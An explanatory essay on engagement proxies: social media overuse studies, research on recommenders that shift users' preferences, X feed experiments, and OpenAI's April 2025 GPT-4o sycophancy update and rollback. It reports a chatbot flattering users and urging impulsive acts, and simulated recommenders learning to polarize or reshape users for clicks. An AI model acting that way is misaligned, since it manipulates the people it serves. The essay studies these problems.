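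The estimate varies widely between people. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The sample was not representative. The study took place early in the COVID pandemic, although the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable over its three months. Participants set limits that matched their ideal use with step-by-step guidance from the surveys, and a limit feature that people had to find in a settings menu would probably have had a smaller effect.

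Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves out habit, which was substantial in this study, and assumes that users judge their visits correctly. Participants in this study underestimated their own use by only about 4%, but anticipating that use did not prevent it.

A company that optimizes a feed for minutes of use counts the unwanted 48 minutes the same as the rest. People can still be glad to have a product they overuse. In their 2026 paper, Allcott and colleagues value the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

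The study also doesn't show how much of the overuse comes from ranking, because everyone used the apps as they were and a web browser has no engagement ranker of its own. Allcott and colleagues suggest that some features are entertaining enough that people would allow themselves more time in future, while others make people want to restrict it. Both kinds raise time spent. If a company gave a new feature to a random half of its users and then offered everyone time limits, stricter limits in the group with the feature would suggest that it was the kind people want to restrict.

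### Staying because everyone else does

People may also use a platform they would prefer didn't exist, because being the only one to leave is worse than staying. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, using real incentives. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms made students better off. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use a platform, the result became negative.

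Suppose a student would want $50 to give up Instagram for a month while her friends stayed on it. The standard measure records this as a $50 benefit. But if she would also pay $20 for Instagram to disappear for everyone, most of the $50 was compensation for being left out. She uses Instagram every day and comes back after every break, but would prefer that it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report that large shares of active users were in this position.

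Microsoft could treat sessions per user as a sign of satisfaction with Bing because one person's searching hardly depends on whether their friends use it. Return visits are a less reliable measure of a social network's value, since people may return because their friends are there, whether or not the product has improved. An ordinary A/B test can't detect this effect either, because everyone else stays on the platform in both groups.

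The trap also limits what deactivation trials can show. A student who quits Instagram while others stay escapes the feed but may miss invitations, and the measured effect combines the two. Students wouldn't miss invitations this way if everyone left. The college study comes closer to this case because it measured how Facebook's arrival affected all students, including those who never joined. However, its estimate for severe depression (0.07 SD) was similar to the 2018 trial's estimate for depressed feelings (0.09 SD), so there is no sign that the effect on a whole community is much larger. This doesn't contradict the finding by Bursztyn and colleagues, who measured how much students valued the platforms, not their mood.

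### The first jury verdict

Thousands of lawsuits allege that social media companies deliberately designed their platforms to be addictive. The first to reach trial was *K.G.M. v. Meta*. Allcott and colleagues report that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so finding it doesn't by itself establish intent. The verdict concerns one case, and the others are still pending. It is compatible with the small average effects in the trials, since a product can seriously harm a few people while barely affecting most. For the same reason, the verdict can't be used to estimate how these platforms affect users in general.

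Much of the public debate over addictive design is about children, but the 2020 experiments recruited only adults. Allcott and colleagues think that young people may have worse self-control problems but may also benefit more from social media. They can't settle either point with their data.

### From a platform to its ranking

None of these studies varied the ranking while leaving people on the platform. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared a week on each of X's two timelines and found nearly identical satisfaction with the platform. But satisfaction with X differs from wellbeing, and the study's 243 participants were too few to detect effects as small as those in the 2020 trials.

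The effect of a platform's ranking on wellbeing could be larger or smaller than the effect of the whole platform. Suppose contact with friends raises wellbeing by 0.10 SD and the ranker lowers it by 0.16 SD. A deactivation trial would measure a net harm of 0.06 SD, but a better ranker could raise wellbeing by much more than that. If all of the harm instead came from users comparing themselves with others, a new ranker would change nothing.

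The studies also don't show whether stronger optimization increases the harm. Facebook had no news feed in 2004 and a heavily tuned one by 2018, yet the estimated harm was about the same size. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because the questionnaires, the users and nearly everything else about Facebook had also changed.

New laws may help to separate these effects. Australia has barred children under 16 from the major platforms, which removes the whole product from an age group at once. New York's SAFE for Kids Act prohibits algorithmically curated feeds for users under 18 without parental consent but leaves the platforms available. If other states keep such feeds, comparing how teenagers' wellbeing changes in New York and elsewhere after enforcement begins would give direct evidence about the effect of ranking, although families who consent will differ from those who don't.

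A platform could find out sooner by surveying users in its own experiments. Facebook tested its 2018 metric at various strengths on a subset of users before launching it. Asking those users the three questions about happiness, depression and anxiety some months later would show whether wellbeing fell as the strength rose. The main requirement is a large sample. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 4,400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. Detecting an effect a quarter as large takes 16 times as many people, or about 70,000 in each group, which is far beyond most academic budgets but small for a company that runs A/B tests on millions of users.

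## Recommenders that change the preferences they are judged by

Someone who found true-crime videos dull in January may watch them every night after a year with a recommender, and give a feed full of them a high rating. They rate the feed honestly, but they would have rated it lower a year earlier.

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system serving them. The testbeds rule it out by fixing the true reward. In a real product, a preference shift leaves several candidates for the true objective, and which system is better can depend on which candidate is used.

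Suppose a recommender shows a user one of two items at each of five steps. Item A is worth 0.6 to the user every time. Item B is worth 0.5 at first and gains 0.1 after each showing, as might happen with an unfamiliar kind of music.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, by any preferences | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| B, by preferences at that step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
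| B, by initial preferences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Showing B throughout scores 0.5 higher than showing A by the user's current preferences, but 0.5 lower by their initial preferences. If clicks track current value perfectly, the proxy value for B is 3.5, so the gap between the proxy and the true value is zero under current preferences and 1.0 under initial ones. More data about the user wouldn't settle which preferences to use, since the example already assumes that we know exactly what the user wants at every step.

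### How a recommender can gain from changing its users

Which item a recommender picks depends on how many steps ahead it counts rewards. If it counts one step, it shows A, because A's reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, and the user never develops a taste for B. If it counts five steps, it shows B, whose total reward equals A's at 1.8 after the third showing and is higher from the fourth. Training a system on total engagement is enough to make it change the user's preferences, without anyone instructing it to, when today's recommendation affects tomorrow's clicks.

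A short horizon removes this incentive, but users' preferences can still change. If B had started at 0.65, a one-step recommender would have shown it immediately because it was already the better item. The user's liking for it would then have risen to 1.15 as a side effect.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Users can become easier to predict because their interests change or because the less predictable ones leave. A short horizon normally keeps the learning algorithm from exploiting this second way to improve, but Krueger and colleagues found that it can start doing so without any change to the reward.

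The researchers tested this with an agent that repeatedly chose between two actions. "Defecting" immediately earned it half a point more than "cooperating", but cooperating raised its next reward by a full point. An agent trained only on immediate reward should always defect, and with the basic learning method it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the agents often cooperated. Each copy still learned only from immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score higher and so be copied. Q-learning, another common method, led to cooperation even without a population. In three of five runs, an agent set to ignore future rewards still cooperated 80–90% of the time.

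A company may run a similar selection process by hand. Its ranker may predict only the next click, but if the company keeps whichever version has the best retention after three months, it is selecting for effects the ranker was never trained to produce.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing a topic at the top of the page increased a user's interest in it, and where how often users returned depended on how much the top article interested them. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests and the make-up of the audience faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't improve their results by changing users. One proposed remedy was to rotate recommenders among separate groups of users, so that no recommender would benefit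 from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

### A simulated recommender that polarizes first

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes accidental influence from influence that a recommender has learned to use. Under its definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its recommendations did not affect users' preferences. Researchers can check this in a simulator by switching that effect off and retraining the recommender, but they cannot switch it off in real users.

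In one simulation, a recommender picked 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. At first, a strongly left-wing user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist article or a right-wing one. Being shown articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side. This greatly simplifies an effect that researchers have reported in real social media users.

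The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, then mostly show articles from the opposing side until the halfway point, and then show articles from the user's own side. Showing opposing articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 10% of right-wing articles and 40% of left-wing ones, and seeing eight right-wing articles raises the second figure to 70%. Over 30 articles, the expected number of clicks is then 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.7 = 16.2, compared with 30 × 0.4 = 12 for showing left-wing articles throughout. The recommender did not use this strategy on centrists, whose preferences it couldn't change.

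Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, so their result shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect, but not that the effect is strong or common in practice. They also found that tampering was hardly necessary, since a simple rule that chose sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with whichever did best did about as well. That comparison isn't quite clean, because the random phase must have polarized some users too. The algorithm still learned to tamper every time they retrained it.

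### Predicting the shift before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users had been shown and what they had chosen, then used it to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences if it were released. They tested the method on simulated users because checking the predictions requires knowing users' true preferences.

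The researchers scored each recommender by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They call the change under random recommendations a "natural" preference shift and use it as a rough stand-in for what would happen without a recommender.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
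|---|---|---|---|
| One-step horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored best of the three by users' current preferences and worst by their initial and natural preferences, the same reversal as with item B. The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. For the last row, the researchers changed the training objective so that recommendations also had to score well by initial and natural preferences. Value by current preferences fell 30% compared with the ordinary long-horizon system, much more than the "slight" drop they describe. The gains by initial and natural preferences are less impressive than they look, because the system was trained directly to improve those scores.

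The prediction model ranked the penalized and unpenalized systems correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalized one. Judged by users' initial preferences, that system scored −0.08, while the model had estimated 1.28. However, the researchers had designed the simulated users to behave more predictably once their preferences moved to certain regions, so that a long-horizon system would gain from moving them there. They acknowledge that real users are probably more complex and that, as of 2022, nobody had measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

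### Whose preferences should count

The researchers in that experiment had to choose how to weight the penalty's three standards, and they weighted them equally. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this kind of choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function depends on a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have. They compare eight possible standards and find a serious flaw in each.

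The five-step example is normatively ambiguous, and the main standards give different answers:

| Standard | Total for A | Total for B | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 3.0 | 2.5 | Ignores later changes of mind, including good ones |
| Preferences at each step | 3.0 | 3.5 | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Preferences at the end | 3.0 | 5.0 | Gives earlier objections no weight at all |
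| Preferences without the system, if the user never meets B | 3.0 | 2.5 | Nobody can observe them, and they may not be good ones |
| Preferences without the system, if the user meets A and B at random | 3.0 | 3.0 | The same, and the answer depends on the baseline |
| Preferences the user would endorse on reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Someone has to decide what the user would endorse |

By the end, B is worth 1.0, so five showings judged by final preferences total 5.0. With random showings, the user sees B half the time on average, so B's expected value rises by 0.05 per step, from 0.5 to 0.7, and the total is exactly 3.0. Even "without the system" therefore has to be defined precisely before the total can be calculated.

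A recommender judged by a user's current preferences can still gain by changing them, although the standard seems fair because the person having each experience evaluates it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. By his preferences at the time, the first exposure scores −100 points and each later one scores 100, so converting him gives a net gain from the third step onwards. Under final preferences, there is a gain even with only one step, because his original preferences aren't counted.

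Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but only if the system learned them before he was converted. If he already believed the theories when it learned them, the best policy would be to keep him a believer and persuade him again if he began to doubt. This standard can also lead a system to push people away from where they started. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that optimized for his initial preferences would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he became.

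Judging a recommender by the preferences people would have had without it allows for those preferences to change over time. But this standard doesn't credit a system for improving them, which is the purpose of a tutoring program or a therapy app. People's preferences also don't always change for the better without the system.

The remaining standard is reflective endorsement, which many people would probably name first. Under it, the user should get what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it carefully. That can't be worked out from the numbers, because the table would be the same whether item B was string quartets or videos of slot machines. Carroll and colleagues use Bob's case to show that the same influence can look desirable if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same. A designer therefore has to make a moral judgement about which preference changes are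 legitimate.

One of the paper's proposals is meant to avoid that judgement. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no system. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. In the five-step example, the rule is too permissive. If having no system is worth zero, both A and B pass easily, and the rule can't choose between them because neither is better by every version's preferences.

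Shortening the horizon does not solve the problem either. Clickbait earns a click now but lowers the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only the next step will recommend it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon accounts for such delayed harms, but it also lets a system increase its reward through slower kinds of influence on users.

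Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no definitive optimum when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Anyone measuring a proxy gap therefore has to state which preferences they are measuring it against. In their Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues surveyed each user once, so they measured the gap against current preferences. Surveying the same people when they joined would have allowed a comparison with their initial preferences too.

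### What feed experiments have found

All of this theory comes from constructed examples and simulated users. Field experiments have mostly measured political attitudes, which are related to taste in content but distinct from it. People can watch much more of one kind of video without changing their opinions.

| Experiment | Change | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked feed to chronological | Three months | None detected |
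| Imitation of YouTube | More partisan recommendations | 23 minutes of viewing on average | None detected, or very limited |
| X, 2023, 3,759 users | Ranked feed to chronological | Seven weeks | None detected |
| X, 2023, 1,206 users | Chronological feed to ranked | Seven weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative |

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The change was large enough to matter. As Guess and colleagues report, people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Reducing reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources had no detectable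 effect on attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues tested the popular idea that recommendations lead people down "rabbit holes". In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they varied how partisan the recommendations were on an imitation of YouTube. This had little effect on participants' views. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

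That is good evidence against a large, immediate effect, but weak evidence about the effect of years of viewing. Even if the researchers had pooled all their participants into two equal groups, they would probably have missed an effect much smaller than 0.06 SD. If each hour of viewing moved attitudes by 0.001 SD, the experiment would have produced a shift of about 0.0004 SD, which no study of this size could detect, while an hour a day for a year would add up to 0.37 SD. Real effects may well level off or fade instead of adding up, but we can't tell which from a single short session.

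The three-month Facebook and Instagram trial has a different limit. It measured what happens when people stop using a ranked feed they have long used. In the five-step example, a user who has seen B five times values it at 1.0, and still does after the recommender stops showing it. An experimenter who compared this user with one still being shown B might find hardly any difference and conclude that the recommender had no effect, although it had doubled the value of B.

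### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test the effects of switching in both directions between a ranked and a chronological feed because X let users choose either one. Without X's cooperation, they surveyed 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023, about a quarter of whom had been using the chronological feed. They then paid a random half of all participants to use the ranked feed and the rest to use the chronological one.

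Among people who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD. It also moved their views on policies and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not detectably change. In a summary published by the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that these may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

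Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the ranked feed promoting conservative content and leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. Among users who shared their account names, 11.7% of those newly moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This is the closest the field evidence comes to item B, since showing people something made them more likely to choose it later. A chronological feed therefore isn't a neutral baseline, because it contains posts from the accounts a person follows, some of which an earlier ranked feed may have suggested.

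The asymmetry is less certain than the main result. Switching the ranking off lowered the share who called the Trump investigations unacceptable by 1 percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, calculated from the reported p-value. That range excludes a fall as large as the 5.5-point rise, but not a fall of 2 or 3 points, and the true rise could have been as small as 0.8 points. The evidence for an asymmetry is stronger on policy priorities, because people who left the ranked feed moved slightly further in the conservative direction, if they moved at all.

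The two groups may also respond to ranking differently. X showed the ranked feed by default, so most people on the chronological feed had chosen it, unlike the majority who never switched. The experiment covered only X, during one summer some months after Elon Musk bought the platform. Its result doesn't contradict the Facebook and Instagram trial, because that trial never switched ranking on for people who had been without it.

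None of these experiments can show whether a ranker had learned to change its users' preferences because doing so raised engagement. X's feed raised engagement and changed opinions, but a ranker that only predicted the next click could have done both. A platform could test this by randomly assigning new users to a short-horizon or a long-horizon ranker for several months. It could then give both groups the same feed, as Google did with its ads, and look for a lasting change in what they clicked on. If it also asked users at the start what they hoped to see, it could judge the change against their answers.

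## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can rate each chatbot answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives developers a more direct signal than clicks or watch time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on these ratings. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

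### Several reward signals in one score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the training. To update ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains a model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves, much as the weights on clicks and replies affect what a feed shows.

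The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that look harmless one at a time can together tip a model toward flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the ratings signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.3 on ratings, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.66. Now suppose a second change, such as memory, lets the model make its flattery more personal and relevant, which raises the flattering answer's primary score to 0.7. The flattering answer then wins by 0.73 to 0.71.

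| Changes made | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ratings signal only | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| More personal flattery only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The flattering response scores higher only when both changes are present, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account doesn't include its weights or scores. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

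It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published a few days earlier, describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how the company normally shapes its models. The fuller account describes them as an additional reward signal that came with this update. In a blog post named after OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them in some other form.

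OpenAI wrote in its shorter explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That sounds like what Pan and colleagues called wrong weights. But the ratings signal may also have the wrong concept, because it measures whether a user liked an answer instead of whether the answer helped. If so, lowering its weight would reduce the harm without correcting the signal.

### Why the review passed it

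OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Specialists' impressions from using the model at length | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No separate result given |
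| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and employees had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not made that research part of the release process.

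The A/B test was the only check that involved ordinary users, and it relied on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. Suppose that, among users who ask about a weak business plan and rate the answer, 60% give a thumbs-up to honest criticism and 75% give one to praise. A model trained on these ratings learns to praise the plan. When OpenAI compares it with the old model, thumbs-up ratings rise from 60% to 75%, and the update looks like a success. If some users who got praise later lose their savings, neither the training signal nor the test result changes.

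The test could still have caught a reward model that predicted users' ratings badly, so that training raised the predicted ratings while real users gave lower ones. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of gap, and an A/B test on real ratings can reveal it. But OpenAI's test couldn't reveal a gap between users' ratings and their interests, because OpenAI used users' approval as the true objective.

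Side-by-side preferences and usage patterns probably share some of the error in thumbs-up ratings, even though they are separate data. Someone who enjoys being told that their idea is brilliant may rate the answer highly, choose it over a less flattering one and return the next day. To detect the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that flattery wouldn't improve, such as an independent grader's judgment of whether each answer was honest.

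According to OpenAI, the expert testers who tried the GPT-4o update before launch didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between those impressions and the good results from the evaluations and the A/B test. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

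### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its fuller account |

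A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. OpenAI could change it within hours to discourage flattery, but the rollback meant replacing the model itself, which the company did gradually to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI reached its conclusion on Sunday after two days of watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Many users were complaining publicly by then, but people who complain online aren't a random sample. The average user may still have liked the update, as the A/B testers had, while a minority found it absurd. OpenAI hasn't published a survey or ratings that would show whether most users came to dislike the answers, so the evidence for a proxy gap is OpenAI's judgment that the answers were worse for users than their ratings implied.

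### The version called HH

Seven months later, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details that OpenAI had left out. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

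In their account, engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then tested these on users, who preferred the responses of one that employees came to call HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. If this is right, OpenAI optimized for users' approval twice, first by training the candidates partly on it and then by picking the candidate that users approved of most. Even if all the candidates had been trained identically, this choice would have favoured the one whose flattery users liked most.

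OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tested HH and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. The company released it anyway, and after the complaints it went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. According to the article, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

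The support for these claims varies:

| Claim | Support given in the article |
|---|---|
| Users preferred HH and returned to it more often | Four unnamed employees |
| Model Behavior thought HH felt off | An unnamed member of the team |
| The team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| Training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked | No specific source |
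| GG was also sycophantic | Altman's public post, which doesn't name GG |
| OpenAI kept GG for its technical gains | No specific source |

OpenAI's own account confirms that A/B testers seemed to like the update, that expert testers had doubts, and that user feedback probably contributed to the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the GPT-5 model that August, states that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the model it left in service. That adjustment would make sense if GG needed correcting as well.

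OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. If the employees are right, though, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's description of a model that felt slightly off, and OpenAI's decision to overrule it is harder to excuse.

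### Return visits as a measure of a chatbot

Companies often check a proxy against return visits, as Microsoft did at Bing. HH would have passed that check, because it reportedly brought people back more often.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues found this controversial because they were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the measure, saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful enough.

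That argument is reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets, but weaker for someone who uses it as a confidant and may return because it praises them. Before the update, OpenAI and researchers at MIT had studied ChatGPT's effects on users, including 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, but it makes frequent use a doubtful sign of benefit. The researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that some people at OpenAI thought the study too small and not rigorously designed, and the company set the idea aside for months.

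OpenAI kept setting usage goals after the rollback. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What the rollback can and can't show

The episode resembles a natural experiment, because OpenAI released the update to everyone and withdrew it a few days later. Sycophancy became conspicuous right after the release, so something in the update was very likely responsible. Identifying which part was responsible, and how much it contributed, is harder for three reasons.

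OpenAI made several changes at once. Researchers usually separate the effects of such changes with an ablation, in which they retrain the model without one of the changes and compare the results. OpenAI presumably already had models with single changes, since it had tested each change separately. It could have scored those models for sycophancy, but it has published no such comparison. The thumbs-up signal is a plausible cause, and OpenAI's statements point to it, but the public evidence can't exclude a large contribution from memory, newer data or an interaction between the changes.

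OpenAI has also not published a sycophancy score for HH or GG, so nobody outside the company can say how large the gap between them was, or whether the system-prompt change on Sunday night removed most of it before the rollback.

The baseline, GG, also flattered users inappropriately. Suppose an older version did so in 5% of its answers, GG in 15% and HH in 30%. Comparing HH with GG would show a rise of 15 percentage points but miss the 10 points that GG had already added. Comparing a version only with the previous one reveals a sudden worsening but can miss a gradual one. This may be why users rebelled against HH in April but not on the same scale against GG in March.

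GG's faults also make it hard to attribute harm to the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Altman and other leaders had begun receiving strange emails from users in March, before HH existed, and the reporters describe the chatbot as excessively agreeable through the spring and summer. HH was in service for less than a week of that period. The cases are a serious reason to worry about sycophantic chatbots, but without a comparison group they can't show how many crises any one version caused.

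### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to doing so on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
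- let some users try certain models early and comment on them;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

OpenAI also undertook to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when it used feedback. It didn't explain how it would measure that.

The GPT-5 system card contained the first sycophancy scores in this series of releases. OpenAI tested each model on a fixed set of conversations that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also graded a random sample of real answers in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

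Grading real answers for sycophancy gave the A/B test the kind of second outcome it had lacked in April. The percentages are relative, so they don't measure how common the behaviour was. A 69% fall could be from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. The comparison also used the latest version of GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure how bad the April update was.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. This penalizes flattery directly but makes the score another proxy. If the grader used in training missed subtle flattery, the model could learn to flatter subtly, and an evaluation with a similar grader would miss it too. The card doesn't specify how independent the two graders were. The A/B results are better evidence than the offline ones because they come from real conversations, although a grader that missed subtle flattery would weaken both.

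OpenAI then turned to related risks. In October 2025 it introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance, which covers answers that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Its later system cards regularly included this evaluation but not the sycophancy score. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has no sycophancy score. Neither the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 card for ChatGPT's current default models, lists a sycophancy evaluation in its contents.

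| Model | Sycophancy evaluation | Emotional reliance in offline tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0.052 and 0.040, against 0.145 for GPT-4o | Measures still in development |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | None | Slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 Instant |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | None listed | 0.963, against 0.995 for GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | None listed | 0.961, against 0.989 for GPT-5.5 Instant (June) |

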